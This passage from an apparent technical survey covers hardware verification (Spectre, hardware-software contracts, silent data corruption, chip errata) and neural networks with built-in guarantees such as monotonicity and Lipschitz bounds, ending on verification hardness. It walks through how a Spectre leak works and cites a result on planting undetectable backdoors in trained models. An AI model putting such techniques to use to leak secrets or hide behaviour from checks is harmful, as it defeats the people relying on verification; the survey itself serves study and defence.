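3. While it waits, the processor guesses that i is valid. It reads the secret byte, which is 83, and then reads B[64 × 83]. This copies that part of B into the cache.
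4. The value of "length" arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards everything it read.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places in B that the byte could have selected. The place at 64 × 83 responds much faster because it is already in the cache, so the secret is 83.

After a Spectre attack, every register and memory location holds the value that the instruction set requires. But instruction sets did not specify how long a read takes or what the cache contains. The Core i7 theorem, that each microinstruction returns the specified result, is therefore just as true of a chip that leaks data. Intel mainly simulated the parts that predict branches and manage the cache, but proving that those parts give correct results would not have prevented Spectre either.

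The branch predictor resembles a learned component behind a runtime guard. It adapts to data, its guesses can be wrong, and a separate circuit checks them and discards the results of wrong ones. This protects the program's results whatever the predictor has learned, but it doesn't protect secrets, because the designers built the check only to protect results.

### Specifying what a chip may reveal

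Guarnieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, propose to add the missing part to the specification. Their contracts define, for each program and input, a list of what the chip is allowed to reveal. A strict contract might list the instructions that the program executes and the memory addresses it uses when it runs without speculation. A chip satisfies the contract if, for every program p and any two inputs s and s′,

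contract(p, s) = contract(p, s′) ⇒ observed(p, s) = observed(p, s′),

where "observed" is everything an attacker can detect, such as the state of the cache. In other words, if the contract's lists for two inputs are the same, an attacker must not be able to tell the inputs apart.

Suppose two runs of the example differ only in the secret byte, which is 83 in one and 84 in the other. Without speculation, the check fails both times and the program never reads A[i], so the two lists are identical. The vulnerable chip caches a different part of B in each run, which violates the contract. Neither run looks wrong by itself, so checking secrecy requires comparing two runs, whereas the Core i7 theorem can be checked against one run at a time.

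A contract also divides the work of preventing leaks between chip makers and programmers. A processor that never speculates can satisfy the strict contract, but it is slow. An ordinary speculating processor can satisfy a weaker contract, which also lets the chip reveal the addresses it uses after a wrong guess. Programmers then have to make sure that secrets don't influence any address, even on paths the program should never take.

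Researchers have built tools to check chips against such contracts. Revizor (2022) tests commercial processors whose designs are secret. It generates short random programs and many inputs, and searches for two inputs that have the same contract list but leave different traces in the cache. It can find violations but cannot show that there are none. LeaVe (2023) works on the register-transfer description and can prove that a design satisfies its contract. Its developers applied it to small open-source RISC-V processors, far simpler than those in desktop computers.

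Commercial systems still depend on individual defences, and researchers continue to break them. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) describes an attack that works on both Intel and AMD chips. The defence makes the predictor's state harmless shortly before the processor uses it. The researchers attacked in the brief gap between these steps using interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work to deal with something else. With all the current defences against this variant of Spectre on, an ordinary user could read the operating system kernel's memory with about 92% accuracy, including the administrator's password entry. The defence depended on the common assumption that interrupts are harmless. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the problem to how Linux implements the defence. If that is right, proofs about the chip alone would not have been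 enough, because the protection depends on both hardware and software.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54505* (2026), an April 2026 entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that can leak data to a program through the floating-point divider of AMD processors. AMD says the flaw affects several generations of processors but considers the practical risk limited. It is unclear whether AMD had formally verified these dividers. A divider with this flaw could still satisfy the theorem about the K5, which says that the chip returns the correctly rounded quotient.

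### Chips that differ from their design

A proof about a design applies to a chip only if the chip is a faithful copy of that design and remains one. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines at Google occasionally calculate wrongly without any sign of failure, and called these cores "mercurial". *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reported that Facebook, now Meta, had identified hundreds of processors with this problem. In one case, a single wrong calculation made rows of data disappear from an application's output (Meta, 2025). Meta puts the rate of silent errors at about one faulty device in a thousand, compared with about one in a million for bits flipped by radiation.

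*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed figures. About 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres have a manufacturing defect that the makers' tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500 at most. About 1,000 per million chips corrupt data silently. That number ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms, with no clear improvement in newer ones. In tests of the faulty processors on two platforms, the median error rate was equivalent to about one wrong output every 1,200 hours.

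Chip makers use scan chains to look for such defects, but testing a chip for more than a few minutes is usually too expensive, and some chips fail only after weeks or months of use. For one of Google's server platforms, a few days of testing before the machines went into service found only 12% of the defective ones. When Google sent suspect chips back, the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of them. Mitra and colleagues note that some of these chips may have had a design bug instead of a defect, and others may have been healthy.

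Defective chips are hard to detect partly because a defect may affect an instruction only in certain circumstances. Multiplying the same two numbers on a defective chip, for example, can give different products depending on what the chip has just been doing. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) exploit this by inserting a second copy of an instruction into ordinary programs and comparing the two results. They tried the method on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspect or known to be defective. It detected 39% more defective servers than the checks already in the same test programs. Of the 100 defective servers they detected, only one made errors when a test repeated a single instruction. The rest made errors only when tests ran longer sequences of instructions, in some cases an entire program. The method misses a chip that always gives the same wrong answer, because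 the two results match.

These faults already disrupt AI training. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 23 graphics processors at ByteDance that had silently corrupted data. Standard stress tests missed over 60% of the company's defective devices. In one case, engineers started the same training job ten times from the same saved state. The model's error suddenly jumped in six of the runs, at varying points, and was normal in the other four. In another case, a processor calculated a remainder wrongly, which made the program read outside a table and crash. The engineers looked for a software bug, but the code was correct. When a calculation goes wrong, ByteDance now repeats that exact calculation on different processors and compares the results bit by bit.

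ByteDance and Google disagree about the cause. Only a quarter of ByteDance's faults appeared in tests before the processors went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year, so Zheng and colleagues blame gradual wear. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, some of which take time to show, and say most failures come too early to be caused by ordinary ageing. The two companies use different hardware and run different workloads, so both explanations may be right.

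Defects can occur in any part of a chip, including parts whose design has been fully verified. A guarantee about an AI system therefore assumes that the individual chips running it work correctly. A verified runtime guard can let through a forbidden output if the processor evaluates the guard's condition wrongly. Meta warns that silent errors can make a model's outputs bypass privacy or integrity policies. Running every calculation on two chips and comparing the results would catch most such errors, but it roughly doubles the cost. Mitra and colleagues consider this kind of redundancy too expensive for ordinary data centres.

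### Intel's unstable desktop processors

In 2024, Intel traced instability in its 13th and 14th generation desktop processors to a combination of design and ageing. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* locates the problem in a circuit that distributes the clock signal within the core and ages especially quickly at high voltage and temperature. According to Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors*, a microcode algorithm had been requesting the wrong voltages. The extra voltage aged the circuit until it needed a higher voltage than before to work reliably.

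Proofs about arithmetic assume that the clock ticks properly and that signals settle in time. Here the processor's own microcode helped make those assumptions false. Intel released several fixes, including one for computers that run for days with light workloads. The fixes reduce further damage but cannot restore circuits that have already aged.

Better verification of the microcode might have helped, but only with the right specification. A proof that the algorithm always requests the voltage in a table would be useless if the table contained harmful values. Someone first has to find out through physical measurements which voltages age the circuit too quickly.

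### Where the known design errors are

Chip makers publish lists of known design errors, called errata. *RemembERR*, a database from 2022, combines the lists for twelve generations of Intel Core processors and for AMD processors since 2008. Without duplicates, the lists contain 1,128 errors. Two people independently classified each error by what triggers it, where it occurs and what it does.

Forty-nine percent of the errors appear only if two or more kinds of trigger coincide, so tests that vary one condition at a time miss them. The most common triggers are changing configuration registers, changing power state, and slowing the processor to save power. Over two-thirds of the errors occur inside virtual machines or require System Management Mode, a mode for low-level control software. Some persisted through 11 generations of processors. Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9% of its errors,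 and AMD suggested none for 28.1%.

Most of these features involve control logic or interactions between different parts of the chip, where chip makers have used proof less than in arithmetic. This is weak evidence that proof prevents bugs, because the properties that make arithmetic units easier to verify also make them easier to test. The lists also do not record which circuits the makers had verified, and they omit errors that the makers fixed before release.

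AMD's Zen 5 processors have a flaw in RDSEED, an instruction that is unusually hard to specify. RDSEED supplies random numbers, such as those used for encryption keys, and sets a flag to show whether it succeeded. According to AMD, the 16-bit and 32-bit versions returned zero too often while the flag indicated success. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62626* (2025) rates the flaw as high severity. A correct 16-bit version should return zero about once in 65,536 calls, so a single zero is not evidence of an error. The Core i7's specifications determine the result from the inputs, which is impossible for a number that must be unpredictable. Engineers could still require the flag to indicate failure whenever the random source has nothing to deliver, and trying to prove that the circuit follows this rule might have caught the error. It is unclear whether AMD had tried to verify this circuit.

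Virtual machines also remain vulnerable. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes an attack on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 that bypasses the hardware features meant to protect cloud virtual machines. Under certain conditions, attackers can change data in such a machine and take control of it.

Surveys suggest that chip designs are less often right the first time than they used to be. Wilson Research Group's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) found that 14% of chip projects achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production. This was the lowest figure in two decades. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) found that only 5% did. The two surveys recruited participants in the same way, but the 2026 figure comes from only 320 people working on such chips, many of them on processors and AI accelerators.

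A low rate of first-silicon success does not mean that customers receive faulty chips. Intel, for example, typically planned for 9 to 12 months of further work after the first design went to the factory. It wanted the first chips to work well enough to start an operating system, so that engineers could test them at full speed to find the remaining bugs.

Logic errors are still a major reason companies have to manufacture a revised chip, but survey participants also blamed firmware, security, power and timing. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that the hardest failures increasingly arise where separately verified parts meet, as in the Core i7's protocol error. Siemens sells verification tools, so it has an interest in describing the problem as growing, though it also warns that the survey does not establish causes. The headline figures do not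 separate projects that used formal verification from those that did not, so they cannot show how much worse the results would have been without it.

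## Which properties can be built into a neural network's architecture?

Some neural network architectures guarantee a property, so nobody has to check the trained network for it. Researchers have built such architectures for monotonicity, bounded sensitivity, symmetry, stability and limits on outputs. All of these properties are easy to state mathematically, without defining real-world concepts such as "pedestrian".

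### Monotonicity

A function is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. A lender might want a network's estimate of default risk to be monotone in the number of past bankruptcies. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because the estimate can still dip between the training examples or beyond them.

The simplest way to guarantee that raising an input never lowers a network's output is to restrict the weights. Each layer computes σ(Wx + b). If W has no negative entries and σ never decreases, raising an input to the layer cannot lower any of its outputs. If every layer meets these conditions, the same holds for the whole network. To keep the weights non-negative, designers let the training algorithm adjust unrestricted numbers and use their squares as weights.

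This works badly with ReLU, the most common choice of σ, which replaces negative values with zero. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that ReLU is convex, meaning that its graph only bends upwards. With non-negative weights, the whole network is then convex too, so it cannot learn a curve that rises and levels off.

*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the example of approximating √x between 0 and 1 with a network whose output is a convex function of its input. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points. If the network's error is below e everywhere, its value is below e at 0 and below 1 + e at 1, so it must be below 1/4 + e at 1/4. Its value there must also be above 1/2 − e, because √(1/4) is 1/2, so e must be more than 1/8. The network's error therefore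 reaches at least 1/8 somewhere, however large the network is.

Sartor and colleagues solve this by alternating ReLU with its mirror image, which replaces positive values with zero. Together, the two functions can produce a step that is flat, rises, then is flat again. The researchers prove that four layers are enough to fit any finite set of monotone data.

Requiring non-negative weights can still greatly increase the number of neurons a network needs. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that ordinary networks can approximate some monotone functions of d inputs with a number of neurons polynomial in d, while networks with only non-negative weights need exponentially many. Their result is for neurons that output only 0 or 1. The rule on weights makes every neuron monotone, which is much stricter than making the whole network monotone, and some monotone functions are far easier to compute using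 non-monotone intermediate steps.

Lattices achieve monotonicity with a lookup table. For two inputs x and y between 0 and 1, the table holds four values, A, B, C and D, one for each corner of a square. In between, the lattice mixes them:

f(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)A + x(1 − y)B + (1 − x)yC + xyD.

As x rises, f changes at the rate (1 − y)(B − A) + y(D − C). This rate is never negative if B ≥ A and D ≥ C, so designers only have to keep neighbouring table entries in order. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) applies this to deciding whether two listings describe the same business, where the score can never fall as the names or the street names become more similar.

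A table with two values per input needs 2ᴰ entries for D inputs, which is over a million for 20 inputs. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) describes this as a weakness even of deep lattice networks, which combine lattices with simpler layers. Each layer of these networks treats the previous layer's monotone outputs as monotone inputs. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses them to forecast probabilities. These forecasts must be monotone because the chance that demand stays below 120 units can't be smaller than the chance that it stays below 100.

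### A monotone network at the Large Hadron Collider

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, present a design that is monotone in chosen inputs and leaves the others free. They start with a network g whose output changes by at most λ when any one input changes by 1. They then define

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ,

where the sum covers the inputs in which f must be monotone. If one of these rises by 1, g falls by at most λ while the added term rises by exactly λ, so f cannot fall. The weights of g may be negative, so Mikulincer and Reichman's exponential bound does not apply.

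LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, uses this design to decide which particle collisions to record and which to discard permanently. About 30 million visible collisions happen every second, and the selection system has to reduce 4 terabytes of data per second to 10 gigabytes per second, according to *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023).

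The physicists are looking for particles that travel a measurable distance, typically about a centimetre, before they decay. They also hope to find unknown particles that live longer than any in their simulated training data. Nolte and colleagues found that an unconstrained network rejected particles that had travelled especially far, partly because detector faults can look similar. In a simplified test with two inputs, the monotone network accepted nearly the same share of particles at all lifetimes above a few picoseconds, but it accepted a few percent fewer overall.

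LHCb uses tiny networks, one for pairs of particle tracks and another for groups of three. Each has four hidden layers with 16, 32, 64 and 32 neurons. The network for pairs has nine inputs and roughly 5,000 weights. It is monotone in four of its inputs, three based on momentum and one on how far the tracks miss the collision point.

Delaney and colleagues tested the monotonic network on simulated decays of a kind absent from the training data. It kept more of the far-travelled particles than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the others. Its acceptance rate still dropped slightly at the longest distances, because monotonicity only constrains how the network ranks particles that are identical in all other inputs, and a particle that has travelled unusually far also tends to look unusual in inputs where the network is unconstrained. *Review of Machine Learning for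 Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the networks also outperform the decision trees that LHCb used before.

Small monotone networks also do well on other tabular data problems. A 37-parameter network by Nolte and colleagues correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the best earlier monotone network, which had 23,112 parameters. Because both networks are monotone, this comparison does not show how much monotonicity itself reduces accuracy.

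### Bounded sensitivity

Image classifiers are often fragile. An attacker can change a picture so slightly that nobody sees a difference, and the network's answer changes completely. A limit on the network's Lipschitz constant prevents this. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. In other words, f never magnifies a distance by more than a factor of L.

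Suppose a network with L = 1 gives an image a score of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.2 for "dog", a margin of 0.8, with every other class lower. The answer can change to "dog" only if the two scores meet. The shortest way is for "cat" to fall by 0.4 and "dog" to rise by 0.4, which moves the scores by √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The scores can't move farther than the image does, so no change to the image smaller than this can alter the class. In general, the safe distance is the margin divided by L√2. Brau, Piras and colleagues stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that computing the safe distance takes only one ordinary run of the network.

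If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.57 allows a change of 0.57 in a single value, or of about 0.01 in each of the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image. Rotating or darkening an image usually changes it by much more. The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the network confidently misclassifies an image, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer for all nearby images.

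A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change to the image of about 0.07 in the worst direction reduced that margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was certified against any change smaller than 0.24.

To build such a network, designers use the fact that Lipschitz constants multiply when one function follows another. If every layer has constant 1, so does the whole network. ReLU already has constant 1. Multiplication by W has constant 1 if W is orthogonal, which means that it only rotates or reflects and so preserves all distances. One way to guarantee this is to let training choose any square table θ and set

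W = exp(θ − θᵀ),

where θᵀ is θ with rows and columns swapped and exp is the matrix version of the exponential function. The result is always orthogonal. For a 2-by-2 table, it is a rotation by an angle that depends on θ, and training can pick any angle without stretching anything. Adding a penalty for non-orthogonal weights is simpler but gives no strict guarantee, because training may stop before the weights get there.

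The constraint does not limit which answers a classifier can give. If a classifier has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all of its scores by L reduces the constant to 1 without changing any answer. But this also divides the margins by L, so the certificates don't improve. Useful certificates require training that rewards large margins, and pushing for larger safe distances lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

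The choice of activation function σ matters more than usual. Under this constraint, a plain ReLU network cannot even represent the absolute value |x|, because ReLU discards part of the signal and the constrained weights cannot make up for it. Many designs therefore use GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups without losing any of the signal. Brau and colleagues report a 2025 proof that ReLU also works if each layer adds its result to its input in a suitable way. Both results cover only functions with a single output.

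### How large have these networks grown?

Until recently, most networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one and two billion parameters. They replaced the usual image filters with a step that shifts part of the data by one position, which preserves distances exactly and takes almost no computation. They also kept the weights orthogonal by making every training step move them within the set of orthogonal matrices.

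The table compares results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. "Certified" is the share of images that a network classifies correctly, with a guarantee that the answer stays the same up to the given distance. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each distance.

| Network | Parameters | Correct, distance 0.14 | Certified, distance 0.14 | Correct, distance 1 | Certified, distance 1 |
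|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Ordinary networks have classified over 80% of these photographs correctly for years, so networks with the guarantee are still more than 20 percentage points less accurate. The guarantee also covers only small changes to a photograph. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by just one of the 255 steps of brightness would exceed a distance of 1.

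Network size helps most at the larger distance. At the smaller one, LipNeXt's certified share is only half a percentage point higher than that of BRONet, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters but was also trained on artificially generated images. In tests at distance 1 with 400 of the classes, making the network four times as wide, which made it about sixteen times as large, raised the certified share from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers beyond 64 brought no further gain.

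Results are much better on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The largest LipNeXt, trained with generated images, classifies 92.7% correctly and certifies 81.7% at distance 0.14 and 55.8% at distance 0.42. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain takes twice as much data as the last.

These guarantees also require trusting the computer's arithmetic, because the theorems assume exact numbers and computers round. LipNeXt saves time by approximating the matrix exponential with a few terms of a series, and it corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. It also trains with low-precision numbers. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of the constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

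Errors in the program that computes certificates can be worse. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray formally verified such a program and found exploitable flaws in an existing one for networks called GloRo. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at distance 1.58, although changes within that distance could fool the network on most of them. A common method of estimating the Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, it underestimates the constant and the certified distances are too large.

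### Does any of this work for language models?

Bounded sensitivity does not yet work for capable language models. These models are transformers, whose central operation, attention, lets each fragment of text draw information from the others. Attention multiplies inputs by each other to decide how much weight each fragment gets, then multiplies the fragments by those weights. Its slope, like that of x², increases without limit as its inputs grow, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

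In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed how attention scales its inputs and limited the weights throughout training. A small model with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text well. They also trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. With a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, the model predicted the next text fragment correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Its average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 156 equally likely fragments, compared with 27 for the unconstrained model.

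The constrained model matched the unconstrained one only when the bound on its sensitivity was allowed to rise to 10²⁶⁴ and it was trained on four times as much text. With a margin of 0.8, that bound guarantees that the answer stays the same only for input changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is too small to be useful. The model's real sensitivity is probably far lower, since its largest internal value on a big sample of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. But a measurement on a sample can't replace a proof.

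Other attempts have had similar results. Some researchers replace the multiplication in attention with a distance, but the Lipschitz bound gets worse as the text gets longer. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) tried transformers on small images and found they did no better than simpler networks with the same guarantee. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of other image networks. They think Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stabilizing training.

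Text also needs a different measure of distance. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipsLev, a method that measures the distance between two texts by the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Its classifiers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 under this measure, so they can guarantee that a few typing errors won't change the answer. They are not transformers, and they only sort texts into classes. Inserting "not" and a space takes only four edits but can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a model that ignored every change of this size would misread some sentences.

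### Symmetry

A symmetry is a change to the input that should have a predictable effect on the output. A layer f is equivariant to such a change T if f(Tx) = Tf(x), and invariant to it if f(Tx) = f(x). For example, if T shifts the input to the right, the output of an equivariant layer also shifts to the right, while the output of an invariant layer stays the same.

The filters in image networks are equivariant to shifts because they use the same weights at every position. In one dimension, a filter with three weights computes

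yᵢ = axᵢ₋₁ + bxᵢ + cxᵢ₊₁.

If every x moves one place to the right, so does every y, whatever a, b and c are. This holds exactly at the edges only if the positions wrap around, as on a ring. Similarly, a network that processes each item of a list in the same way and then adds up the results gives the same answer for any order of the items.

Designers can also make any network invariant to quarter turns of an image by averaging its outputs for all four orientations. Turning the image only changes the order of the four outputs, so their average stays the same. This takes four times the computation, but designers can avoid much of that by building the symmetry into each layer.

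Symmetry helps only if the task has it. A network whose output doesn't change under half turns cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9. In LipNeXt, a less obvious example, the shift step wraps around at the edges and so treats all positions alike. Hu and colleagues got better results when they broke this symmetry by filling the edges with zeros, which they suspected gave the network information about position. Their best version kept the wrap-around but added explicit position data to the image.

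Combining two guarantees can also leave very little freedom. Hu and colleagues prove that if a filter on a single channel (one layer of values, such as the red part of an image) wraps around at the edges and preserves all distances, it can have only one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. A 3-by-3 filter then has only 18 possible settings (nine positions and two signs) instead of nine free weights. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts and puts the learned weights in the orthogonal matrices that mix channels.

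### Stability

Some networks run in a loop, for instance as controllers or audio filters, and carry an internal state from one step to the next. The new state is F(h, x), where h is the old state and x is the current input. Suppose F has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9 in h. If two copies of the network start in different states and receive the same inputs, the distance between their states shrinks by at least 10% at every step. Such a system is called contracting. After 50 steps, at most about 0.5% of the original distance is left. If a disturbance of size d shifts the state at every step, the total error stays bounded, at no more than d(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10d.

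Designers can obtain this contraction by scaling the layers described above by a factor of 0.9. Recurrent equilibrium networks require only that a weighted distance between the states shrink, so the ordinary distance may grow for a while. Their formulas turn any parameter values into a contracting network, so ordinary training methods work unchanged.

Brau and colleagues describe a use for layers with a limited Lipschitz constant in audio software that imitates analogue circuits. Neural networks replace some of the circuit's components, and the software repeats a calculation until the values settle. With an unconstrained network, they might never settle. Limiting the Lipschitz constant makes the repeated calculation contracting, which guarantees that the values settle.

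Contracting networks cannot hold a memory indefinitely. Two copies that receive the same inputs always end up in nearly the same state, even if they started in different ones, so such a network cannot imitate a light switch, which stays up or down depending on what someone did hours ago. A task that needs lasting memory requires storage outside the contracting part, and the guarantee does not cover that storage.

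### Limits on outputs

Keeping a single output within a range is easy. For any number z that a network produces, 95/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is between 0 and 95, so it can safely serve as the tank controller's shut-off level.

A limit on several outputs together needs a projection layer, which replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. Suppose a network controls two pumps that may deliver at most 5 litres a second between them, and it proposes 4 and 3. The layer subtracts 1 from each and passes on 3 and 2. For a limit of the form a·y ≤ b, the corrected output is

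y − a · max(0, a·y − b)/‖a‖².

If y already satisfies the limit, the layer doesn't change it, so the network can still learn any behaviour that satisfies the limit. If the right answer is permitted, projection can't increase the error, because it never moves an output farther from any permitted one. HardNet applies this idea to several linear limits at once, and the limits may depend on the input. Because the layer is part of the network, training can take its corrections into account.

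Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, enforce rules about the order of a classifier's scores. Their main example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It relies on a 2-gigabyte table of advice, which is too large for many aircraft, so its developers compressed the table into 45 small networks. Each network scores five options: no change, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Other researchers wrote ten safety properties for these networks and found that they violated some.

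One of the ten properties requires that "no change" never have the highest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Leino and colleagues enforce such rules with a final layer that checks which rules apply to the current input and reorders the scores if they break one. Nine of the ten properties have a form this layer can enforce. They prove that any answer the network gives obeys the rules, whatever its weights. The layer keeps the network's first choice whenever the rules permit it, and it returns no answer only if the rules contradict each other for that input.

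In its designers' tests, the layer added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds, regardless of the size of the network. Finding an order that satisfies a complicated set of rules could take very long in the worst case, but the designers expect this to be rare in practice. The layer works like a runtime guard inside the network, and it protects only in situations its rules cover. For example, the formal version of the rule about approaching aircraft applies only between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and above certain speeds, so it permits any advice at 1,499 feet.

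### What happens when parts are joined?

Monotonicity and symmetry are easy to preserve when layers are combined. Composing or adding two increasing functions gives another increasing function. Composing or adding equivariant layers also preserves equivariance, provided that the layers are equivariant to the same symmetry.

Lipschitz constants multiply when parts are applied in sequence, so the guarantee is useful only if each constant is very close to 1 or below it. A hundred layers with a constant of 1.1 can magnify a change nearly 14,000 times. When the outputs of two parts are added, their constants add too. Transformers add each block's output to its input, which can double the constant even if the block has a constant of 1. Newhouse and colleagues instead take a weighted average of the input and output, which keeps the constant at 1. But they had to relax the limits on the network's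 weights to get good predictions, and the constants then multiplied to 10²⁶⁴.

Contracting parts remain contracting if they only pass signals forward, but a feedback loop can make them unstable. Suppose two parts have states h and k. At each step, h becomes 0.5h + 2k, and k becomes 0.5k + 2h. Each part is contracting on its own, since it halves its own state and treats the other's as an input. Together, they multiply h + k by 2.5 at every step. To guarantee stability, the designer also has to limit how strongly the parts affect each other. This matters for any controller, because it forms a feedback loop with the machine it controls.

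Limits on outputs are the most fragile. A later layer can undo them, and even averaging can break the rule for approaching aircraft. ACAS Xu has only uncertain information about its situation, so it averages each option's scores over several possible situations and picks the option with the highest average. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and "no change" scores 0.5 in both. A left turn scores 0.9 in the first, a right turn scores 0.9 in the second, and all other scores are 0. "No change" isn't the highest score in either situation, so the self-correcting layer changes nothing. But "no change" averages 0.5 and each turn averages only 0.45, so the aircraft flies straight on. A rule that always ranks one particular turn above "no change" would survive the averaging, but someone would have to choose that turn in advance.

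## Can networks be trained so that their properties are easy to check?

If the architecture does not guarantee a property, developers can train a network and then try to prove that the trained network has it. The property usually concerns a range of inputs. For example, the network must classify as a cat every image that differs from a given cat photograph by at most 2 brightness steps out of 255 in each pixel value. The weights are fixed after training, so the proof must show that no input in the range violates the property.

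### Why checking is hard in the worst case

A ReLU neuron is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. For any fixed set of active neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. Verification is difficult because there are so many possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. Each of the 45 networks for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu has 300 ReLU neurons, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

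*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An input that violates a property is easy to confirm once found, but an efficient method for always finding one, or proving that none exists, would also solve thousands of other problems with no known efficient solution.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU neuron is enough to compute

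y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. To negate a statement, the network computes 1 − q. A network that adds up the results for n conditions can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the output n is possible could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The inputs of a real network can also lie between 0 and 1, and the method that Katz and colleagues use to exclude such values does not work as printed. It requires an expression to be at most ε, which is true of every input. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in 2021, in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. One simple fix is to add an output x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x and require it to be zero. For inputs from 0 to 1, the output is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

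NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Katz and colleagues found that many practical problems are easier. Their tool, Reluplex, handles the two states of a neuron separately only when necessary. They first tried it on eight simple problems about ACAS Xu. Reluplex solved each within 93 seconds, while five general-purpose solvers could not solve most of them in four hours.

They then checked the ten safety properties. One limits the score for "no change" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, which took about 110 hours in total, and ran out of time on the other four. Another requires that "no change" never be the worst-rated option in a similar situation. It failed on 35 networks, which exposed a fault in the specification. People later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour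 repeating their previous advice.

The worst case matters more if the developer is dishonest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains an unrestricted network can hide behaviour in it that no efficient check will find.

### Bounds in place of exact values

Most verifiers calculate with ranges instead of going through every combination. If x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 2 and 3, then x + y lies between 2 and 4. A program can work through a whole network like this, layer by layer, with little more computation than running the network twice. If the final range contains no forbidden outputs, the program has proved the property. This method, called interval bound propagation, is sound, but the ranges it produces are often far too wide.

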